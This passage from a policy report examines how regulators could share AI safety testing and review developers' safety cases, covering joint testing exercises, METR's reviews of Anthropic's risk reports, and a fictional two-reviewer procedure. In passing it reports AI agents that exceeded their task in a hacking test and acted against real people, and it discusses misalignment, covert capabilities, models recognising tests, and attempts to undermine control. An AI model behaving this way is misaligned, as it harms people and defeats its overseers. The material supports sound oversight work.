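Grading was harder still in the third exercise, which tested AI agents, models that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the better of two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question. Human graders failed these agents for starting the task, while some AI graders passed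 them because they had not finished it.

The human graders also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The report gives two different figures for the larger model's pass rate in English, 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section.

The Canadian team found that a good safety score can reflect a lack of ability. In some tests the agents looked safer in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at using the tools in Farsi. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

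### Settings and faulty tasks

In the other part of the third exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office measured how well two open models could hack. They tested the models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, on two sets of challenges, Cybench and Intercode, and changed one setting at a time.

The choice of challenges affected scores most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of Intercode attempts but only about 11% of Cybench attempts. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had the next largest effect. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive to the change. The report's summary of key findings mistakenly attributes the decline to Model F, so a reviewer who read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

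Changes to the prompts and tools had no significant effect overall. Doubling the limit on the amount of text a model could process during a task did not help either. That result may already be out of date, because in mid-2026 Britain's renamed AI Security Institute found that allowing agents more computing power changes their measured capability. Tests that use a limit high enough for one generation of models may therefore underestimate the next.

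Some of the tasks were faulty. The instructions for one task were to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults in the test environment may have affected 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable models could probably have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may understate what the two models could do.

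Identical settings do not guarantee identical results either. Model F had both successes and failures across repeated attempts at 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did at 39. Two institutes that each tried such a task once could easily record opposite results.

### Relying on another institute's results

These differences could change a regulator's decision. Suppose a law required extra security for any model that scores above 80% on a test of dangerous abilities. If two reviewers' methods produced scores as far apart as those on the reading test, one reviewer would record about 83% and the other about 73%, and the law would require extra security only under the first score.

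When testers get different scores for a dangerous ability, the higher score usually deserves more weight because it shows that the model can perform that well. A low score may only mean that the tester gave poor instructions or stopped too early. Similarly, one successful attack on a model's safeguards proves more than many failed ones. A reviewer who relies on a reassuring result therefore needs to know how hard the first tester tried.

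Besides the final score, a second reviewer would need the exact version of the model, the prompts and settings, the number of attempts, the grading rules and, if possible, the full transcripts. Singapore's team corrected its mathematics score only after the three institutes had compared code and logs.

AI reviewers have an advantage over medicines regulators because a second AI institute can rerun a sample of the first one's tests, whereas a second medicines agency can't realistically repeat a large clinical trial. The second institute needs access to the same model, however, and recent events have shown how easily it can lose that access.

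### Who tests models before release in 2026

In both the United States and Britain, developers still submit unreleased models for government testing voluntarily. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Britain's AI Security Institute has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the institute rules out seeking to impose requirements on developers.

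In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a hacking test and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). If Britain and the United States had divided the testing, as the Access Consortium divides a drug dossier, there might have been nobody to do Britain's share during the pause.

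On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that the White House had asked both companies not to give the new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Under such a policy, governments test in sequence instead of in parallel, and the second tester may not get the model until after its release.

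By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may now share models with Britain before release, but they don't have to. The developers' home government was able to block a foreign reviewer's access, and then allow it again, without changing any law. An international body that depended on voluntary access could be blocked in the same way.

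It is unclear whether the two institutes still test unreleased models jointly, as they did in 2024. In October the British institute still described its American counterpart as a partner in testing. The American body has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Other governments cooperate mainly on methods. The EU AI Office contributed technical expertise to the network's third exercise and ran some of the hacking tests (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025)). These tests used open models, and there is no public sign that the office shares developers' confidential files with other institutes. South Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office and customer-service work (Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation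 of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June 2026. In 2024, Belfield suggested that the network could grow into an international AI agency, but its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suits a group of researchers better than a future licensing body.

China was not a member of the network in 2024 and did not take part in any of the three exercises, although it had committed to setting up an institute. There is no public sign that it tests unreleased models with other governments. Foreign institutes can still test Chinese models that developers publish openly, but by then anyone else can download them too. The AI Security Institute found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven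 months earlier.

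## The safety documents AI developers already give to reviewers

Government testers can learn a lot from a model alone, but a reviewer also needs the developer's argument and evidence to judge whether the model is safe enough. Frontier developers already write these down for regulators, the public and outside evaluators. Much of the content of these documents overlaps, but they have no agreed format like the common technical document in medicine.

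### Filings in Brussels, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter send the EU AI Office a Model Report on each model.

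California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's legislators agreed to make it similar to California's law.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Safety framework, and a Model Report on each model | Safety framework, and a transparency report on each new or substantially changed model | Much as in California |
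| Recipient | The AI Office | The public, and the state's emergency office for risks from internal use | The public, and a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Timing | By release, with a short extension in some cases | By release | Much as in California |
| Updates | When the safety argument no longer holds, and at least every six months for the most capable models | Yearly review of the framework, and a new report when a model changes substantially | Much as in California |
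| Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Confidentiality | The full report is confidential, and the company publishes a summary where this helps to reduce risks | The company may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain the redactions | Much as in California |

The Model Report comes closest to a safety case. In it, the developer describes the model and its safeguards, explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, and names the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also includes test results with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and any reports by outside evaluators. This should give a reader in Brussels enough material to dispute the developer's reasoning. A Californian transparency report needs only a summary of the risk assessment,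 its results, and how far outside evaluators took part, so its readers may see little more than the conclusion.

A developer could still write most of this once. The description of the model, the tests, the safeguards and the outside evaluations could form a shared core. The developer would send the full version to Brussels and publish a shorter one for the two states. Incident reports and California's regular summaries of risks from internal use would stay separate, like the local module of a drug dossier.

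The core would have to follow the broadest rules. The EU Code covers harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, while the state laws start at 10^26. Some models therefore need a Model Report but no state report.

A developer can't satisfy SB 53 by filing in Brussels, or the Code by publishing in California. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept equivalent federal rules, but only for incident reports. Neither California nor the EU approves models before release, so there is no approval decision for another regulator to recognise.

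A common legal format could also lead companies to put less in their filings. Besides its main safety policy, Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework is weaker than the main policy and contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If regulators shared only the legal document, they could be reviewing the company's minimum commitments while its fuller argument stayed in a voluntary report.

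### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's fuller argument is in its risk reports. The second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. It addresses three broad dangers: misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend; the automation of research and development; and chemical and biological weapons.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a safety case in all but name. It argues for low risk through eight claims:

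- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Known misalignment should cause little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should cause little harm.
- Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
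- They would be somewhat likely to limit harm from the pervasive kind.
- The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
- The risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Several claims have numbered sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The section also contains a review by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

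Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Where METR agreed, and why

METR has acted as a second reader of these reports. In three reviews during 2026, it agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict but not with much of the reasoning:

| Review | Section | METR on the verdict | METR on the reasoning |
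|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | Agreed that the risk was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Best guess was that the risk was low | Limited capabilities mattered more than safeguards or alignment training |
| November | Automated research, August report | Agreed that the catastrophic risk was low | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

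In the May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

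METR agreed with the dossier's conclusion but found that the dossier did not adequately support it. A reviewer could have approved this poor dossier if it had checked only the conclusion, but would have had to object if it had checked only the support. METR also published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so later readers can see which weaknesses METR found before Anthropic fixed them.

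The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

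The difference in reasons matters for the next model. If a model is safe because Anthropic trained it well and watches it closely, a more capable successor may be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much damage, that argument weakens with every improvement in capability. A regulator that recognised only the verdict of "low" would not learn which argument the first reviewer had accepted, or how soon it might stop applying.

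In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought these models might already have passed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A regulator whose duties depended on that threshold could have reached a different decision from the same evidence.

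### What the public version left out

METR had read private versions of the August report, and in both sections the withheld material was less reassuring than the published text. After reading examples that Anthropic had removed from the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In the public version of the section on automated research, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more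 informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. Two examples can't show that companies deliberately withhold bad news, and companies have legitimate reasons to keep such figures private. Still, a second reviewer with only the public report would have been too optimistic in both cases.

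METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

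Outsiders can't check most of what AI developers give reviewers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A second regulator could use that table to see which evidence to ask for. Without that evidence, a regulator that relies on the assessment is trusting METR's judgment.

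### What evaluators may see and publish

The terms of access determine how far that trust is justified. For its October review, METR worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require certain redactions. It also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, on more limited terms.

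In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same level of access. The company signed agreements with four assessors in November, but its pilot appears much more restrictive than he promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require certain redactions but has no veto |
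| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what employees say before Apollo publishes it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest training run based on rewards, and later its monitoring system | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
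| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the general terms. Under Apollo's rule on interviews, if an employee told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from the system's logs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

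Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the most detail about its terms. From early December, its staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, transcripts from past training and tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for further access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's and that the lab will report which requests OpenAI declined.

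The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before release, and Amodei's proposed waiting period concerns this internal use. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, but names no public authority that would receive them.

Wider access does not make an evaluator fully independent either. Partway through METR's assessment of research speed, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving models and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could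 affect its future access to companies.

These evaluators have at least begun to record their working conditions in a comparable way. Transluce will use AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for those conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the agreement. A regulator deciding whether to rely on an evaluator's report could see from such a record what the evaluator asked for and did not get.

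### When a model keeps changing

A regulator that receives a good assessment still has to check that the model assessed is the same as the one it is reviewing. Part of this is easy. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and a developer can compute a short code from the file, called a cryptographic hash, that changes if any of the numbers change. If two reviewers get the same code from their files, they have the same weights.

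But users deal with more than the weights. The developer adds a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), filters, monitoring and tools, and may change these from week to week or vary them between countries because of local law. A French and a Canadian reviewer could therefore receive identical weights and still assess systems that behave differently.

Some claims in a safety case depend on only some of these parts. Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is mostly about the models. Its claims about limiting harm depend on how it monitors them, and may not hold for a customer who runs the same model elsewhere. A second reviewer could accept an earlier assessment of the first kind of claim after checking the weights, but would need to reassess the second kind whenever the safeguards changed.

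Even the developer may not know that its safeguards differ from their description. Anthropic disclosed in its report that it had failed to notice earlier an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. Comparing documents would not have exposed such a gap, so a reviewer would also have to test the system people were using.

Reviews also go out of date quickly. METR's November review of the August report discussed models dated 15 July. METR published its two reviews of the report 97 and 113 days after that date, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator that took even four months might therefore be judging a model that most users had stopped using.

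The EU Code's requirement to name the conditions under which a safety argument fails would help a second regulator decide when to reopen the review, provided that the conditions were specific. The regulator could check a score on a named test, but it would have to guess what counts as "a significant change in capability".

### Evidence that is risky to copy

Some of the evidence a second reviewer needs is confidential for good reason. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's November assessment were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. Publishing a method that makes AI research faster could increase the danger that the safety case is supposed to address.

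Each extra organisation that holds a file adds to the risk of a leak. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one holder and nearly 10% with five. The real chances are unknown, but an international system that sent every dossier to dozens of governments would give thieves many more places to steal it from.

The embedded assessments deal with this by bringing reviewers to the evidence. METR's staff work at Anthropic on the company's equipment, and OpenAI supplies devices and workspace to Transluce. The companies don't have to send their most sensitive files to another organisation, and they can keep a record of who opened them. A second regulator could send its own specialists to read the same material on site. For less sensitive evidence, it might use a restricted website like WHO's.

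When reviewers read documents on site, the company controls the equipment and can withdraw access, and reviewers may find it harder to use their own tools or consult colleagues back at their office. Transluce, however, has negotiated the right to run some of its own tools and tests. A regulator in a small country might not be able to keep specialists at several companies, so it would depend more on other reviewers.

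A company with good reason to keep a training method out of a published report may not have the same reason to withhold it from an official who is bound to secrecy. If an AI developer signed a letter of consent like those in Project Orbis, a second reviewer would not have to work from the public version.

### Templates for a safety case

Reviewers may struggle to compare safety cases even when they can read the same evidence. Lee and colleagues note that developers lack standard terms, so two teams that each call a model "robust" may mean different things.

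Current work on misalignment shows this difference in structure. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims. Apollo will assess four at OpenAI: that training did not reward attempts to undermine control, that demanding tests do not provoke such attempts, that none have occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind them. The last roughly corresponds to Anthropic's claims about safeguards. But none of the four matches Anthropic's first claim, about limited covert capabilities, which is close to the reason METR found most persuasive. The comparison is only partial because Apollo's four claims are the scope of one assessment, not OpenAI's whole safety case.

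Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates to make safety cases more orderly. They first classify the claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case. Claims may concern, for example, what a model can do or the constraints on its use. Arguments may be direct demonstrations, comparisons with an alternative, causal explanations, risk estimates or appeals to a norm. Evidence falls into seven families, including experiments, expert judgment, formal proofs and data from real use. A template then shows how to link these parts into a full case.

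They add four patterns, which are shorter pieces of argument that a developer can reuse for common problems:

- discovering through tests what a model can do
- comparing a system with what people used before, when there is no correct answer to measure against
- keeping the case valid as the system changes
- deciding whether a risk falls below an agreed threshold

For the third problem, Lee and colleagues suggest linking claims to live measurements. A claim that a filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests could be linked to the filter's measured failure rate, with an alert to both the developer and the reviewers if that rate rose too far. This would suit frequent updates better than a fixed document, but it works only for claims that can be measured continuously.

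The proposal is still far from a common dossier. Its worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, not a frontier model. Its categories also overlap deliberately, so two developers could file the same test under different headings, which a drug dossier's fixed numbering prevents.

A template also does not set a standard of evidence. In May, METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and a miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey. Anthropic could have put the same survey under the correct heading in any template. To rule out such flaws, reviewers would have to agree on details such as how many people to survey and how many attempts a test needs. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to compare what the two companies accept as proof, though their redactions could keep it from publishing the comparison.

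## How one AI safety case could go through two reviewers

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They also want countries to share incident reports, and the new body might have UN backing (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). If governments set up such a body, a developer may have to submit the same safety case to it and to a national regulator. Researchers have suggested several ways to combine the two levels of review, but they have mostly not specified the procedure.

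### Published proposals

Belfield's International AI Agency might eventually send its own auditors into data centres. Belfield expects companies to welcome some harmonisation of national rules, because they don't want to supply the same information repeatedly or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify countries instead, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A developer would then deal mainly with its own regulator.

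*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that comes closer to two reviews of one model. National AI safety institutes, linked in an international network, would evaluate every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and could demand a safety case. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause the model's development. The proposal doesn't specify how many institutes must agree, or what happens if they disagree.

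Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to need one another's test results. They cite Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), who argue in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, because these tests require security clearance and deep access to the model.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares Britain's AI institute with the EU AI Office and makes the most detailed suggestions on what to share. The two could collaborate on a task, coordinate so that their work fits together, keep each other informed, or work separately. For model evaluations, the options include recognising each other's results, agreeing on who tests which systems, and having both institutions interpret the results where the methods are uncertain. Each institution could also set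 its own risk thresholds, which Thurnherr and colleagues regard as partly a political choice. The paper leaves policymakers to choose among these options case by case. It doesn't cover the case of two vetoes, because the British institute can't refuse a model.

Other proposals concern what reviewers would need before they could work together. The think tank IFP wants national institutes to develop both joint guidelines on automated AI research and the technical means to verify what developers do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developers can work under limits that outsiders can verify and audit.

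The procedure below builds on these ideas and on the medicines timetable. The reviewers share facts and test runs, but each decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

### An invented application

The company, model and results in this example are fictional. Larkfield, a developer, wants to release a model called L7. Most customers would use it on Larkfield's servers, but some large customers would run their own copies. Larkfield needs approval from both its national regulator ("the regulator") and an international body ("the agency"), and either can refuse.

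Larkfield asks for joint advice 60 days before it expects to file, while L7 is still in training. The company sends both reviewers one letter with its questions and its consent for them to exchange confidential information. Within 30 days, the reviewers hold a joint call with the company and then reply separately in writing.

Joint advice on medicines takes more than five months from request to final letter, which is a long time for a company that releases several models a year. But Belfield notes that the most capable models take months to train, so the advice need not delay Larkfield if it asks early enough. Much of the advice should also cover test methods that the company can reuse for its next model.

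The most useful question is what a test result would mean. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would clearly justify action, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Larkfield therefore asks whether both reviewers would accept a trial in which untrained volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without L7.

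The reviewers could also agree on a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability might lead to real harm. According to the AI Security Institute, it was still an open question whether evaluations should always use one when members of the international network discussed it. If the reviewers can't agree on one before testing, Larkfield at least knows that it may need to provide two kinds of evidence.

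Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes the lack of agreed test methods as a gap in the European system and mentions a RAND proposal for a task force on evaluation standards. The AI Security Institute reports that the network has completed its first best-practice guide, which should make results easier to compare.

### Dividing the file

Larkfield submits one dossier with a common core and a separate part for each reviewer.

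| Part of the dossier | Contents | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Core: capability tests | Results on biology, hacking and AI research, with settings and transcripts | The reviewers divide the new test runs, and each repeats a sample of the other's |
| Core: safeguards | Filters, refusals and attempts to get past them | Each reviewer attacks the safeguards separately |
| Core: security | Protection of the model's weights and limits on staff access | One reviewer inspects, and the other relies on its report |
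| Core: monitoring | How Larkfield detects misuse and responds to it | The reviewers share the facts, and each judges whether the system is good enough |
| National part | Domestic law, local languages and essential services that would use L7 | The regulator |
| International part | Harm across borders and use in countries without their own testers | The agency |
| Overall argument | Why Larkfield considers the remaining risk acceptable | Each reviewer judges it separately |

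Security is the part of the case where one reviewer can best rely on the other's work. Scholefield and colleagues note that security audits are better established and more standardised in other high-risk industries than tests of AI models are, and they would let accredited private bodies do the audits. Checking the same locks and passwords again would probably reveal little, but a second team attacking the safeguards may try something the first did not think of.

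Sharing test runs requires some trust in whoever ran them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed countries' readiness partly by whether the national accreditation body had signed an international mutual recognition arrangement. Such arrangements could help reviewers accept each other's laboratories, but they can't show that a particular AI test measures the right thing.

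Each reviewer should also keep some test questions secret, so that Larkfield can't train L7 to answer them. Secrecy may not improve every test, though. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which developers compete on benchmark scores. Hiding the test items brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The simulation was not about safety reviews, but its mixed results are a reason to use both published and secret questions.

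Separate risk thresholds are easier to justify for some parts of the dossier than others. If the regulator tolerates more risk of errors in domestic tax advice, other countries lose little. For an engineered virus, the stricter threshold applies to everyone, because Larkfield needs both approvals to release L7.

### From filing to decision

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield files with both reviewers and fixes the version of L7 under review |
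| 1–30 | The reviewers exchange results from the shared test runs, but no opinions |
| 30 | Each reviewer records its first view, and only then do they exchange them |
| 35 | The reviewers meet without Larkfield |
| 40 | Larkfield receives one list of questions, marked to show who asked each one |
| 58 | Larkfield sends all its answers to both reviewers |
| 65 | Both reviewers meet Larkfield |
| 70 | The reviewers hold another call if they need one |
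| 85 | Both reviewers have recorded their decisions and reasons |
| 90 | They publish the two decisions together |

The order and the two main meetings come from the timetable that Thor and colleagues give for joint advice on medicines. The extra call is borrowed from EMA and FDA, which allow for one after they have met the company.

A first view has to be specific enough to compare with the final decision. Each reviewer writes down whether it would approve L7 on the current evidence, lists its objections in order of importance, and says what would change its mind.

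With a shorter review, the regulator could finish by about day 70. It then records its decision but doesn't publish it until day 90, because a published approval would pressure the agency to approve too. The wait doesn't delay Larkfield's release of L7, which needs the agency's approval anyway.

Ninety days is an ambitious schedule. In medicine, a review of this length produces only advice. METR spent more than eleven weeks on one question, how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The schedule is plausible only if the early advice has already settled most questions about method and both reviewers have enough staff. Ninety days would barely fit within the longer version of the waiting period Amodei proposes.

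### Delay and effort

The figures in this example are assumptions. The regulator needs 60 days for a full review, and the agency needs 75. If Larkfield goes to the regulator first and waits for its decision, filing with the agency then takes another 15 days. Coordination adds 10 days to a parallel review, and a reviewer that relies on the other's report needs 20 days to check it.

Effort is measured in team-days, where one team-day is a day's work by one reviewer's whole team. The two teams are the same size, and coordination fully occupies both.

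| Arrangement | Days until both have decided | Team-days of work |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 60 + 15 + 75 = 150 | 60 + 75 = 135 |
| Parallel review | 75 + 10 = 85 | 60 + 75 + 20 = 155 |
| Reliance, agency first | 75 + 20 = 95 | 75 + 20 = 95 |
| Reliance, regulator first | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| Work-sharing in halves | 37.5 + 10 + 10 = 57.5 | 67.5 + 20 + 20 = 107.5 |

In the last row, each reviewer assesses half the dossier and then spends 10 days checking the other half.

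Parallel review takes 65 fewer days than separate reviews but 20 more team-days of work. Reliance and work-sharing save a lot of effort but make the second decision less independent.

Parallel review is not always faster than reliance either. When the quicker reviewer goes first, reliance is faster if the check takes less than 25 days, which is the 15-day difference between the two reviews plus 10 days of coordination. Coordination could easily take longer. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* warns that collaboration takes staff time and capacity, and possibly money. If coordination took 30 days, parallel review would take 105 days and be slower than reliance in either order.

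L7 goes through a parallel review with some work-sharing. Suppose that testing and fact-checking make up 40% of each review. Each reviewer does half of this work and repeats a fifth of the other's half, so it does 60% of the testing and fact-checking it would have done alone. That saves 16% of the whole review (40% of 40%). The total falls from 155 team-days to about 133, roughly the same as for two separate reviews. The time falls from 85 days to 73, which leaves some room for delays before day 85.

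The effort matters because testers are short of money. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the American testing centre can't assess models reliably and systematically on a $15 million budget. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year. An international agency could easily start with less than either amount, and would then, in practice, need to share test runs.

### When the reviewers disagree

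On day 30 the regulator's record shows that L7 succeeded in 44% of attempts at a set of simulated network attacks. The agency repeated the same tasks and got 61%. At the meeting on day 35, the teams compare their logs and find that the regulator's software had stopped many attempts too early. A corrected run gives 60%.

If the reviewers' measurements differ, they should exchange their settings and transcripts and repeat the test within ten days. If they still can't explain the difference, both should use the higher score for a dangerous ability.

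The agency's testers got past L7's safeguards in three of 200 attempts, and the regulator's in none of 200. These results don't really conflict, because the combined success rate is 0.75%, and at that rate a team would see no successes in 200 attempts about 22% of the time. If malicious users made 10,000 attempts of similar quality, about 75 would succeed.

The reviewers now agree on the facts but still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. The regulator approves the whole release because Larkfield can detect misuse and close accounts quickly. The agency accepts this argument for L7 on Larkfield's servers, but refuses to approve the copies that customers would run themselves, because Larkfield can't see what users do with them.

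Larkfield may therefore release L7 on its own servers but may not supply copies. Each use needs both approvals, and a refusal applies only to the uses that its reasons cover. No third body breaks the tie, because that would replace two decisions with one. The reviewers publish their separate reasons and a short joint statement that they disagree about acceptable risk, not about facts, methods or law.

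Written reasons matter because a second reviewer can learn nothing from an unexplained refusal, and the developer can't tell what to fix. The advocacy group ARI says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

The reviewers do have to settle disagreements over conditions that Larkfield can't meet at the same time. The regulator wants the company to delete conversation records after 30 days to protect privacy, but the agency wants it to keep them for 180 days to help investigate misuse. They agree that Larkfield will keep only suspicious conversations for 180 days.

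Larkfield can appeal the refusal to a different team at the agency, and that team has 30 days to reconsider the same evidence. Larkfield can't appeal to the regulator.

### When one reviewer is late

EMA and FDA agree that joint advice should not stop either of them from meeting its own deadlines. The same should hold for the two AI reviewers. A reviewer that expects to be late must say so by day 75, list its open questions and set a new date no later than day 120. The other still publishes its decision on day 90.

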